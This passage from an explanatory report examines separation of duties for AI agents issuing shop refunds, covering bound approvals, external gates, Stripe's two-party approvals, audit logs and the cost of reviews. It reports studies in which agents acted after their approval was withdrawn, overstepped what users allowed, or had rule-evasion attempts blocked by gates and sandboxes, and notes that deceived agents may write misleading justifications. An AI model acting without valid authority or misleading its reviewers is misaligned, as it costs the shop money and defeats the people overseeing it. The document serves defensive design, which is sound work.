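5. The payment service, also ordinary software, confirms that the approval is genuine, unexpired and unused, and that the order hasn't changed since.
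6. It marks the approval as used and sends $90.00 to the card.
7. It logs the proposal, the two agents involved, the time and the result.

The payment service holds the payment company's key, and the issuer is the only agent that may call the service. If the issuer held the key, it could skip the fifth step.

| What the approval names | Value | What could get through without it |
|---|---|---|
| Order and return | Order 4417, return 2051 | A refund on another $90 order, for a coat the customer kept |
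| Amount | $90.00 | A payment of $900 |
| Destination | The card that paid | $90 to somebody else's account |
| Version of the order record | 7 | A full refund after the shop has already given a discount |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after approval | A forgotten approval that the issuer uses next month |
| Serial number | 8830 | The same refund twice |

In the fourth step, the issuer sends only the serial number, and the payment service pays the refund described in the stored proposal. The issuer therefore has no field for entering a different amount. Kodathala and colleagues applied the same principle in their reference design, a gateway between the agent and its tools.

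If the proposal passes between systems, software can protect it with a fingerprint, a short string calculated from the whole record. Changing $90.00 to $900.00 changes the fingerprint, so the payment service can detect the edit by recalculating the fingerprint. Both systems must first write the record in the same standard form, because "90" and "90.00" would also produce different fingerprints. The approval service then signs the fingerprint with a key that neither agent can read.

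The payment service must accept each approval only once, even when requests arrive together. Two copies of the issuer might submit approval 8830 at the same moment, and if the service checks both requests before marking the approval as used, it pays twice. Checking and marking the approval therefore have to be a single step that only one request can complete.

The payment company's system is separate from the shop's, so the connection can fail between marking the approval as used and paying the refund. If the service pays first and then crashes, the approval still looks unused and the refund could be paid twice. If it marks the approval first, the worst result is that the customer has to wait. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, also treats an approval as used even if the tool then fails, so another attempt needs a new approval. A shop can avoid some of these repeat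 approvals if its payment company recognises a retry by its reference number and doesn't pay it again.

### When the facts change after approval

An approval can match the refund exactly and still be out of date. Suppose the approver accepts the return at 10:00 and the issuer reads the approval at 10:02. At 10:05 the warehouse opens the box and finds it empty, so the shop withdraws the approval. If the issuer pays at 10:10 without checking the approval again, the shop has refunded an empty box.

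Santos-Grueiro tested this with three tasks from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark: an address change, a return and a cancellation. Five models each attempted all three, and in one version the account's approval disappeared just before the agent's first change. Without a check at that moment, the agents made the change in 13 of 15 runs. The benchmark's scorer gave all 13 full marks because it tests only whether the database ends up as expected. With a check at that moment, none of the 15 changes went through, which follows from the design and would hold for any model. A shop that judges its agents by completed returns could miss changes made without valid approval.

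The final check must also find a single approval that satisfies every condition. Suppose the approver approves a $90 refund when the order record is at version 7. The shop then gives the customer $30 back as a price adjustment, which moves the record to version 8. The approver approves a new refund of $60, then withdraws that approval when the box turns out to be empty, but nobody withdraws the old $90 approval. Software that checks the conditions separately will find a live approval for $90 and an approval that matches version 8. It may therefore pay $90, even though the $90 approval was for version 7 and the version 8 approval has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro proves, with a machine-checked model, that checking each condition separately can allow such a payment even when every record is genuine.

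If the approval and payment systems are separate, the payment system can't be certain that the approval is still valid when it pays. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval system issue a short-lived reservation for the exact refund. If the approval is withdrawn after that, the refund may still be paid, but only for a limited time. If the reservation lasts five minutes and each system's clock is within two seconds of the true time, the payment can happen at most five minutes and four seconds after the reservation is issued. The decision that a return meets the policy can stand for weeks while the coat is in the post, as long as the permission to pay lasts only minutes.

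### Telling an agent to ask first

A control that is much easier to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "get approval before issuing a refund". The agent then has to recognise that it is about to issue a refund, remember the instruction and judge whether something it has read counts as approval.

Jing gave three models an instruction of this kind and had them decide what to do in 150 cases involving computer operations, such as deleting protected files, five times each. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. However, Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone could confirm its own request. In a shop where somebody else answers, asking would be the right response, so 78.1% is too high there.

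The models' inconsistency is harder to discount. Even at the setting meant to make answers most repeatable, the models gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. A manager who tried the instruction once and saw the agent ask would learn little about whether it would ask the next time.

Santos-Grueiro's larger study found a similar weakness in agents that had to notice a change. The instructions said to act only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. In 36 runs per model, something changed partway through. Without a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a notice, those numbers fell to 1 and 0. When the agents could instead look up the current status with a tool, GPT-5.6 Sol generally did so, and its number fell to 2. Sonnet 5.5 used the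 tool in only 12 runs, and its number fell to 22.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because, without the notice or the status tool, the models could have discovered only 14 of the 36 changes. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol missed 8 of those 14 and Sonnet 5.5 missed 9. The instruction is still somewhat useful in a shop, since an agent that usually asks will waste less time on refunds that the payment service would refuse.

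### A gate outside the model

Jing's alternative divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts each action, and a gate with fixed rules allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person. If the person doesn't respond, the action is refused. An executor checks the approval again before running the action, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent can't modify the gate, its rules or the log. In the shop, the payment service would be the executor, and whoever reconciles payments with returns would be the auditor.

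Jing tested the design on 313 cases, which included ordinary work, dangerous operations, attempts to get around the rules, misused approvals and deliberate faults. Of the 117 attempts to get around the rules that could run, 115 (98.3%) succeeded with no controls between the agent and the computer. A simple rule-based gate cut that number to 51, and the full set of roles cut it to 36 (30.8%). Adding the operating system's sandbox, which restricts what a program can access, reduced it to 9 (7.7%).

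The fall from 98.3% to 7.7% is therefore a poor measure of what separation achieves. The sandbox stopped 27 of the 106 attempts that the whole system blocked, and it would restrict a program the same way no matter who had approved it. The simple gate stopped most of the rest, but it applies fixed rules and is not a second agent with its own judgement. A shop's nearest equivalent to the sandbox would be a limit in the payment service that applies however convincing the approval looks, such as never refunding more than the customer paid.

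The evidence for binding is cleaner because the two versions of the system differed in only one way. In the second, Jing made the executor compare the exact contents of the file with what the gate had approved. In 31 cases, something changed after approval or someone misused the approval itself. The first version blocked 19 of these (61.3%), and the second blocked 28 (90.3%).

An earlier version compared only the description of the action, so it ran files that had changed since approval. In two of seven tests, this deleted a decoy file. Another version accepted the same approval more than once. Jing found both faults by running the system, after design reviews had missed them. A shop can use a test account to request $91 after approving $90, submit an approval a second time, or submit one after it has expired, and check whether the system pays.

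Jing's paper is a preprint by one author about operations on a Windows computer, not refunds, and it doesn't cover agents that collude. The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran a subset of the attempts on the real sandbox, 5 of 66 succeeded (7.6%), but they weren't the ones the model had predicted. The full system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

### Whoever writes an action doesn't run it

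It is easier to tie the approval to the refund if the agent that pays can't edit what it pays. Amazon's L3M has a similar general rule that whoever writes an action can't also authorise it. Eisenach and colleagues describe three stages. A writer prepares a file but can't run it, a gate approves the file's exact contents, and an executor runs those contents but can't change them. When a person has approved a file of build commands, the run takes no further values from the language model.

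The same sequence can involve two agents. A builder writes and compiles a program but has no permission to run it. A runner receives the compiled program with its fingerprint and can write only to a new output folder. A deceived builder may produce a harmful program, but nobody runs it unless it is handed over. The runner can't alter the program, even if an attacker deceives it. Likewise, a deceived issuer in the shop could pay approval 8830 or leave it unpaid, but couldn't turn it into a different refund.

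L3M lets engineers separate the builder from the runner but doesn't require it, so a shop that gives one agent both roles doesn't get the protection of that separation. Eisenach and colleagues prove properties of individual checks in L3M, but they don't prove that a whole session is safe.

### Stripe's approval rules

Some shops can get much of this from their payment company. Stripe processes payments for online businesses, and software connects to it with an API key, a credential whose permissions the business can restrict. Stripe's *API keys* says a business can tag a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent when creating it, and Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains what happens next.

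By default, a refund requested with an agent-tagged key needs approval. Stripe pauses the refund, returns an error to the agent and sends a request to the designated reviewers on the business's team. A user can't approve their own request. If a reviewer approves, Stripe completes the refund automatically, and if a reviewer refuses, nothing changes. Requests that nobody has approved expire after 14 days.

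Stripe completes the refund itself after approval, so the agent doesn't have to submit it again, possibly with a different amount. If the agent tells the customer "your refund is on its way" before a reviewer has approved the refund, that may turn out to be false, because the reviewer can still reject it.

A return record can change during the fourteen days that a request stays open. Stripe has no access to the shop's warehouse records, so a reviewer who approves on day 13 may be relying on a scan that the warehouse has since corrected. The shop could tell reviewers to check the return record again before approving, or to refuse any request more than a day old.

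The default rules also cover payouts, outbound payments and transfers, currency conversions and cancelled subscriptions. They don't cover credit notes or changes to a customer's balance, although a business can add rules for both. A customer can spend a balance much like store credit, so an agent whose key allows balance changes may be able to bypass the refund rule.

A shop could require approval only for refunds above $100, or only when the number of refunds in an hour exceeds a limit. Using both conditions would make it harder for an agent to give away a large sum in many small payments.

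The protection depends on the tag and on the rules staying in place. A restricted key without the tag has the same permissions but none of the default rules, so an engineer who picks the wrong option during setup can give an agent the power to pay refunds alone. Administrators can also change or delete the default rules. Stripe lets a business require approval for creating, changing or deleting a rule. A shop that relies on refund approvals should turn this on, because otherwise one administrator can remove the second party from every refund the agent makes.

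Stripe treats an agent's key and the account's administrator as separate actors, so even a shop with only one employee can use the approvals. The owner can then catch the agent's mistakes, but the approvals do not restrain the owner. In a larger shop, an employee designated as a reviewer could apparently tell an agent to refund a friend and then approve the request. Under Simon and Zurko's advice to group everything that one person controls, the employee and the agent would count as one party.

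Reviewers also need an accurate description of what they are approving. An agent can attach a written justification to a Stripe request, and a deceived agent may write a misleading one. Kodathala and colleagues tested the effect of the description with 15 language models as reviewers. The reviewers caught 30% of the attacks when the requesting agent described the action, and 98% when trusted software generated the description from the action itself. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. The study did not include human reviewers, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. A reviewer at the shop should see the order, amount and card from the stored proposal, with the agent's explanation marked as the agent's own.

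### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records authority in signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the customer is buying, a linked Payment Mandate covers the payment, and each has a receipt. The parties can use these documents as evidence in a dispute. Working groups at FIDO, an industry body that sets authentication standards, will continue to develop AP2 as a standard.

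AP2 is designed for purchases, but a signed refund approval would have the same strengths and weaknesses. The signature can show who approved a $90 refund and that nobody has altered the approval since, but not that the coat came back. It also doesn't stop an issuer from sending $900 unless something compares the payment with the signed amount before the money leaves.

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has an accurate record of the order, the agent's provider of the instruction, and the payment service of the charge, but these records may not link the charge to the task. Luitel says AP2 supplies some of the missing evidence but doesn't decide who bears the loss. He also wants the retailer to check the customer's signed limits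 at checkout, which would prevent the purchase rather than help settle the dispute afterwards.

### What the log has to record

A log lets the shop find out which control failed. Each entry should include the proposal, the approval's serial number, the identity of each agent, the records it fetched, the time and the outcome. The log should also record refusals, because repeated attempts to reuse approvals may be the first sign that an attacker controls the issuer.

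L3M logs each action before starting it and adds the result later. If the shop's payment service did the same and crashed before recording a result, the log would still show the attempted refund, and someone could ask the payment company whether it went through. If the service logged refunds only after paying them, a crash could leave a paid refund missing from the log.

Neither agent should be able to edit the log. A common safeguard is to store in each entry a fingerprint of the previous entry, so that changing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also rebuild the chain, so the shop should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system that the log's administrators don't control.

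A log that nobody has tampered with can still be incomplete. When two processes wrote to Jing's log at the same time, it silently lost 9.66% of the records, and with eight processes it lost 31.32%. Making the processes take turns stopped the losses, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Jing's log reader also skipped damaged lines without reporting them. A shop with several issuers could lose entries the same way on a busy day, and any review that started from the log would miss those refunds. The person who reconciles refunds should therefore start from the payment company's list of payments and check that each has a log entry and an approval.

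## A person, a second agent or a fixed rule as the second party

A bound approval ensures that the shop pays exactly the refund the second party accepted. The shop still has to decide whether that second party should be a person, another AI agent or a fixed rule in ordinary software. All three can stop a refund, but they err in different ways, and only a person can be held responsible for a mistake.

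### Four refund requests

| Request | What a rule can settle | What needs judgement | Who can answer for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $90 coat returned unworn on day 12 | The order, the date, the amount, the original card and the warehouse scan | Only the coat's condition, which the warehouse inspects | The manager who set the returns rule |
| A $60 lamp that arrived cracked, with a photograph | The order, the delivery date and any earlier claim for the same lamp | Whether the photograph shows this lamp, and how it broke | The manager who decided which claims an agent may settle |
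| $90 to a bank account the shop has never paid | That the account is new and the payment must wait | Whether the request really comes from the customer | The employee who confirmed the customer's identity |
| A coat returned on day 41 after a stay in hospital | That the 30-day return period has ended | Whether to make an exception | The manager who granted it |

For the coat return, the rule is enough as the second party. A second agent could compare the same dates and amounts, but it would occasionally get one wrong, and a person would probably stop paying close attention by the hundredth coat. The most likely mistake is in the warehouse's scan, which neither the agent nor the person could correct remotely.

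A fixed rule can't interpret the photograph of the lamp. A second agent can, and it may notice that the lamp is a different model. But an agent or a person can rarely tell from a photograph whether the courier or the customer caused a crack. The shop can ask for the lamp back, or it can accept some doubt on cheap items and let the agent settle claims below a limit such as $75. Whoever sets the limit is responsible for losses on claims below it.

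In the case of the new bank account, a second agent reading the conversation can't reliably tell the customer from a thief using the customer's login, because both would write much the same thing. An employee can call the phone number the shop had on file before the request. An agent could make that call too, since most of the protection comes from using the old number. A person is still the better choice because the shop is unlikely to recover money sent to a thief, and these requests should be rare.

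A fixed rule would reject a coat returned late because the customer was in hospital, unless the rule included an exception for hospital stays. A second agent can consider the customer's explanation, but Seymour Cash, the AI agent Anthropic used as a chief executive, granted most of the requests for leniency it received. A manager who makes an exception knows that it costs the shop money and can later explain why another customer didn't get one.

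Dayos, a company that automates office software, sorts its internal IT requests in a similar way, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Dayos considered how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study shows that a company can run such a scheme, and it reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence costs, but it gives no error rates that would help readers judge whether Dayos sorted the requests correctly.

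### How carefully people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, the company reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Most of the commands are probably safe, so neither figure proves that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently do object to some things. That comparison is imperfect, though, because a user may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

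Anthropic also ran an experiment that tested attention more directly. A research company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

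The testers were working on a practice project with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an employee handling a shop's money. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the result while making the automated check the default on several of its plans. But the gap is very large, and an employee would have to be much more careful than the testers to close it.

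The overlap between the testers' refusals and the automated check's is more relevant to separation of duties. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, when they would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been independent of the check's. Requiring both to agree would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A shop that had an equally inattentive employee review its issuing agent's refunds would lose almost as much as it would without the employee, even though it would have two parties on record.

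Attention also fell with repetition. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Some of that drop could reflect which testers reached 50 requests rather than declining attention, if those who clicked fastest also saw the most requests.

Researchers distinguish this fatigue from automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has been reliable. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes reviewers who stop forming their own understanding of the task and therefore don't notice when the system is wrong. Shorter shifts might reduce fatigue, but they won't correct the trust a reviewer develops after seeing the approver be right 400 times in a row. Making the approver more reliable could therefore make the person who checks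 it less useful.

People who find approval requests tiresome may also turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. In the shop, an employee who ticked "always approve this agent" would reduce the number of parties needed to issue a refund from two to one.

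### Good proposals or inattentive reviewers

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping. For refunds, the rate is a very weak test of this. In the illustrative shop, the approver forwards 9,360 of the month's 10,000 requests, and only 50 of those are invalid, so even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them.

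A manager would struggle to tell a good reviewer from a poor one by their approval rates. Suppose two reviewers never refuse a valid refund, but one catches 90% of the invalid ones and the other catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. The first lets through 5 of 50 invalid refunds and approves 99.5% of all requests. The second lets through 43 and approves 99.9%.

Response times are more informative, and IMDA recommends tracking them too. A reviewer who approves in two seconds can't have opened both the order and the warehouse record. But a slow response may only mean that the reviewer was away from their desk.

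Planted errors give a much clearer answer, and the shop can also use them to test its agents. Reid and colleagues include them among their suggested controls. If the shop plants 50 invalid refunds during the month, the better reviewer should refuse about 45 and the worse one about 7. Reid and colleagues would also compare what reviewers catch at their normal workload with what they catch when they have plenty of time. If an employee catches 45 with plenty of time but only 20 at the normal workload, the workload is too heavy and the shop should send that person fewer refunds. If the employee catches 20 both times, more time won't help, and the cause may be missing evidence or poor training.

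### Nurses who check each other's work

Hospitals used second checkers long before software companies did. Before a patient receives certain high-risk medicines, two nurses verify the key details of the patient and the drug. An older study, summarised in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. Its researchers doubted that this 29% fall mattered clinically.

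If a second checker removed 29% of the illustrative shop's 50 wrong refunds, about 36 would remain, compared with 5 if the checker were independent and as good as the first. Checking medicines differs from checking refunds, and some medication errors may occur after the nurses have finished checking, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that a second person adds as much attention as the first.

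*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* is slightly more encouraging. It reports missed antibiotic doses on 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions and attributes a 30% reduction in risk to double-checking. Nurses may have double-checked different kinds of prescription from the ones they checked alone, which would make the 30% hard to interpret.

The research as a whole is inconclusive. The same paper cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* describes what is apparently the same review, by Koyama and colleagues, in stronger terms, as finding that double-checking "is not an effective intervention". Most studies comparing one checker with two either didn't define an independent check or didn't measure whether nurses carried one out, so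 they can't show whether independent checks are ineffective or nurses seldom do them properly.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that the second nurse's check ranges from independent to "primed", and a signed record doesn't show which kind took place. In a primed check, one nurse might hold up a syringe and say "five milligrams, yes?" The equivalent in the shop is a screen that displays "Recommended: approve" above the order details. The review also lists obstacles nurses face, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a feeling that the check isn't necessary. An AI agent has an advantage over a person because interruptions and crowded wards don't affect it, but the approver's conclusion can still prime it.

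The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organisation, ranks checklists and double-checks fourth among seven strategies for reducing errors, and advises hospitals to use double-checks judiciously. The shop should probably be just as selective about what its employees double-check. An employee has more reason to read each request when reviewing ten requests a day to pay new bank accounts than when reviewing all 312 of the approver's daily acceptances, most of which are routine coat returns.

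### What a fixed rule can't see

A fixed rule gives the same result for the same inputs, and a customer cannot change that result through persuasion. IMDA therefore advises organisations to prefer rules that software enforces over instructions in an agent's prompt, especially for riskier actions. It accepts that a model may work better for risks that are hard to define, such as harmful content.

Hospital research offers some indirect support for using electronic systems rather than second checkers. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* covers two studies of electronic systems for managing medicines. Both found a modest but significant fall in errors, and both found that the kinds of error differed from those made with pen and paper. A shop that replaces a clerk with a rule should likewise expect fewer of the old mistakes but some new ones.

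One weakness of a fixed rule is that it doesn't check whether its inputs are true. If it pays a refund whenever the warehouse has scanned a parcel, it will pay even when the parcel contains a brick instead of the product. Cyber Sierra, a company in IMDA's case studies, had a related problem with an agent that filled in security questionnaires from expired documents. Its engineers labelled each document with its version and expiry date so that software could exclude the old ones. The shop could label its returns policy in the same way, but this would work only if somebody entered the right dates.

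A rule can also be too broad. Almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users have written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules let it run any program written in a common language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything. Similarly, a shop's rule that exempts "returns from existing customers" from review might cover almost every return.

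A fixed rule can also fail in cases its writers didn't foresee. If a courier strike delays 300 parcels past the 30-day return deadline, the rule blocks all 300 refunds, whereas a sensible clerk would have asked a manager after the first few. The mistake is easy to find and correct, though, because all the refusals have the same cause and can be fixed with one change to the rule.

Like a manager's standing permission, a fixed rule doesn't add a party to the coalition count, because nobody makes a new decision when it runs. Separation depends on who supplies the facts the rule needs. If the rule requires a scan that only the warehouse can record, the approver can't get a refund paid without the warehouse. But even a rule that looks strict lets the approver issue refunds alone if the approver can fill in every field itself.

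Terminal 3, a data privacy company, combines a rule with a human decision. By its account in IMDA's framework, its human resources director authorises each month's payroll in advance, specifying which records an agent may use and the most it may pay in total. Hardware outside the agent's control then blocks anything beyond those limits. A shop's manager could similarly approve a monthly budget for exceptions. The agent could then help the customer who had been in hospital without waiting for a manager, and repeated false claims of hospital stays could cost the shop no more than the budget.

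### A model that can't hear the argument

A second agent is most useful for cases like the cracked lamp, which a fixed rule can't decide and which are too numerous for a person to review attentively. It could be built like Anthropic's automated check, which reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanation of why the action is safe. When Anthropic also gave the check the agent's messages and tool results, it performed worse on a test of overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes further than the user allowed.

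The check still missed 17% of 52 real actions of this kind. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated one user's request to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. A refund agent could similarly mistake an employee's note saying "please sort this customer out" for approval of a refund. The agent should require an approval that names the refund, as the payment service does.

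Anthropic still recommends that users carefully review changes to high-stakes systems themselves rather than rely on its check alone. This advice is compatible with the 13.6% result if people save their attention for a few important decisions.

IMDA lists conflict between agents as a risk. In its example, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints while another agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Separation of duties uses two agents so that they can disagree in this way. The disagreement becomes a failure only if nobody resolves it and the customer is left waiting, or if the support agent has already promised the refund.

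### Advice and law

IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions and lists making payments as an example. Taken literally, this would require a person to approve every refund. But IMDA also says that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale, and it describes arrangements where a person approves only payments above a set amount. It recommends keeping approval requests short and clear about the risk, and refusing an action by default if the human supervisor can't be reached.

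Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, presents the framework as guidance for organisations in its launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

The Australian report has even less official force, because it doesn't commit the government to anything. Reid and colleagues wrote it at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, with funding from Australia's industry department. They include separation of duties among the practices that organisations can extend from people to agents without reinventing them. They suggest that automated policy could handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review actions that are irreversible or novel or have serious consequences. They leave the choice of controls to each organisation.

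Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires a second approval for a narrow purpose. An organisation may not act on an identification made by certain biometric systems until at least two people have separately verified it. According to the text reproduced by Blue Note Logic, these must be "natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority, so two AI agents wouldn't satisfy the requirement, and neither would one person and a rule. The word "separately" seems to exclude a primed check, although the article doesn't specify how an organisation would prove that its reviewers worked apart.

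The rule covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face from a security camera with a database of pictures without the person's active involvement. The European Commission says this category excludes systems that verify a person's claimed identity. A camera at a stadium entrance is also excluded if visitors have to step in front of it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

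The requirement doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Even then, Article 14(5) won't require a second person for an ordinary refund. A shop that wants that check will usually have to rely on its own policy or its payment company's settings, such as Stripe's default human review of refunds requested by agents.

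### Who answers for a refund

Adding a second agent gives the shop another check but nobody else to hold responsible. Reid and colleagues point out that threats of dismissal or legal liability don't work on agents, and that an AI can't answer for what it does. A clerk who wrongly pays $900 may lose their job, so they have a reason to double-check the refund. The shop can replace an issuing agent that makes the same mistake, but the prospect of replacement won't have made the agent careful.

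The usual reply is that the shop can make a named person responsible for each agent and keep a log of what the agent did. This works well for compensation and repair, because the customer has a company to complain to, as Air Canada's customer did, and a manager must find the cause and fix it. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning that responsibility to particular roles in advance, because investigators can't always find a single decisive mistake afterwards. For example, the approver may have read an unclear photograph reasonably and the issuer may have applied a reasonable limit, but the shop may still have refunded a lamp that the customer dropped.

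Named owners are a weaker substitute for the clerk's own caution. A manager responsible for 9,000 refunds a month can't have examined them all and can fairly answer only for the overall results, such as the error rate and the speed of the response when it rose. Even for that, the manager needs power over the agent, or they would only be taking the blame. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, take away its tools and reverse its actions.

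One criticism of double-checking among nurses is that it diffuses responsibility, since each may rely on the other. To reduce this risk with the new bank account, the shop should record one employee as having confirmed the customer's identity, even if a second person releases the money.

The chain of accountability also has to end with a person. IMDA says an organisation should tie each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. But a supervising agent can't be held accountable, and the members of a department may each assume that someone else is watching the agent.

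The approver and the issuer should have different owners, because a manager who could change both agents' permissions could get a refund paid alone.

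## The cost in speed and wrongly refused refunds

A second party slows down every refund it checks, and nearly all the customers who wait are owed their money. In the illustrative month, the approver accepts 9,360 of 10,000 requests, and only 50 of those are invalid. The table gives a rough size for each cost, based on invented rates.

| Cost | How it arises | Size in the illustrative month |
|---|---|---|
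| Waiting | Approved refunds queue for the second party | Minutes or days, depending on how busy that party is |
| Reviewer time | A person reads the order and the warehouse record | 312 hours, at two minutes for each approval |
| Model calls | A second agent reads the same records | $187, at $0.02 a check |
| False refusals | The second party refuses customers who are owed money | About 186 more customers, if it wrongly refuses 2% |
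| Failed handovers | An approval never reaches the issuer | 47 unpaid customers, if one handover in 200 fails |
| Stalled work | Either party is unavailable | 14 hours instead of 7, if each is down 1% of the time |

If a handover fails, the approved refund goes unpaid and doesn't appear on the payment company's list. Anyone who reconciles from that list will miss it, so someone should also list the approvals that are still unpaid after a day.

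### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the share of approved refunds that are wrong, k the share of those that a review catches, c the cost of a review and A the amount of the refund. A review saves p × k × A on average, so it pays for itself when

A > c / (p × k).

In the example shop, p is 50/9,360, or about 0.53%. If an employee costs $60 an hour, a $2 review lasts two minutes.

| Review | Cost | Share of errors caught | Pays for itself above |
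|---|---|---|---|
| A careful person | $2 | 90% | $416 |
| A person who catches half | $2 | 50% | $749 |
| A person as inattentive as Anthropic's testers | $2 | 13.6% | $2,753 |
| An automated check | $0.02 | 90% | $4 |

On these figures, a person should review only large refunds, while an automated check is worth running on almost everything. But the formula leaves out false refusals, and including them changes the result for the automated check. If a review wrongly refuses a share f of valid refunds and each refusal costs the shop F, the condition becomes

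A > (c + (1 − p) × f × F) / (p × k).

With f at 2% and F at $20, the automated check pays for itself only on refunds above about $87, more than the shop's average of $80. The careful person's threshold also rises by about $83, from $416 to $499, a much smaller proportional increase. If the automated check refused 11.1% of valid refunds, the rate at which Jing's full system refused legitimate tasks, its threshold would be about $463. The rate of wrong refusals affects the threshold far more than the price of a model call does.

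The $20 is a plausible guess. A customer who doesn't get a refund can ask the bank to reverse the charge (a chargeback). The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), a survey of 1,278 merchant professionals, puts the average cost of resolving a dispute that the merchant considers illegitimate at just over $80. If a dispute over a valid refund costs about as much and one in four wrongly refused customers starts one, disputes alone cost an average of $20 per refusal. Lost sales would add to that. In the National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), 71% of shoppers said a poor returns experience made them less likely to shop with that retailer again, though survey answers are weak evidence of what people do.

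The formula also treats the whole refund as lost. If the approver wrongly accepts a coat on day 41, the shop still has the coat and may be able to sell it. Reviewing late returns therefore saves less than reviewing empty boxes.

Rare large losses are a reason to keep the reviews. An average of 50 ordinary mistakes is little help in estimating the damage from a stolen key or a misread policy that produces hundreds of bad refunds in a week, and a loss that leaves the shop unable to pay its suppliers hurts it more than the same sum spread over five years. The average also leaves out deterrence. Some people would send back a brick in place of the product if they didn't expect someone to look in the box, so the month's count of 50 errors may be low partly because of the reviews that the shop is thinking of dropping.

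### How many returns are fraudulent

The threshold depends heavily on how many requests are invalid, and estimates differ. In a National Retail Federation survey, 358 professionals at large US merchants estimated that 9% of returns were fraudulent. The figure excludes returns by customers who buy several sizes and send most back, or who wear something once and return it. The federation ran the survey with Happy Returns, a UPS company that sells returns services.

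ReBound Returns' *Retailers Lose £29 Million to Returns Fraud Across 1 Million Orders* gives a rate of 3.9%, based on a million returned orders from July 2025 to May 2026. ReBound also sells returns services, but at least it counted transactions. Its numbers are a little odd, because £29 million over 39,000 suspicious orders is about £740 per order. Either its clients sell expensive goods or the two figures count different things.

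The careful person's threshold would fall from $416 to $222 if 9% of the illustrative shop's requests were invalid, and rise to $539 if 3.9% were. Both thresholds are well above the price of a $90 coat, so the disagreement about the rate doesn't affect whether a person should review ordinary returns.

National loss totals are less useful for this purpose because a shop can't work out from them what share of its own returns is false. Cifas' *Refund fraud could be costing UK retailers over £5 billion a year* publicises research from the University of Portsmouth, while the British Retail Consortium's *Greater collaboration is key* gives the median estimate from that research as £2.3 billion.

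Button, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Return to sender*, studied posts from online forums and Telegram channels, including discussions of retail employees who help fraudsters. They chose some channels because of those discussions, so the posts can't show how common such employees are. In a Chargebacks911 survey described in The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 highlights gap in friendly fraud estimates*, nearly a quarter of merchants reported fraud or collusion by employees. An employee who reviews refunds may therefore be a fraud risk, which the $2 formula doesn't include.

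### How a queue grows

A reviewer who can handle 30 cases an hour can still fall behind when an average of 29 arrive, because requests come in bunches and some take longer than others. In the simplest standard model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the mean time from a request's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(capacity − arrivals), which is one hour in this case.

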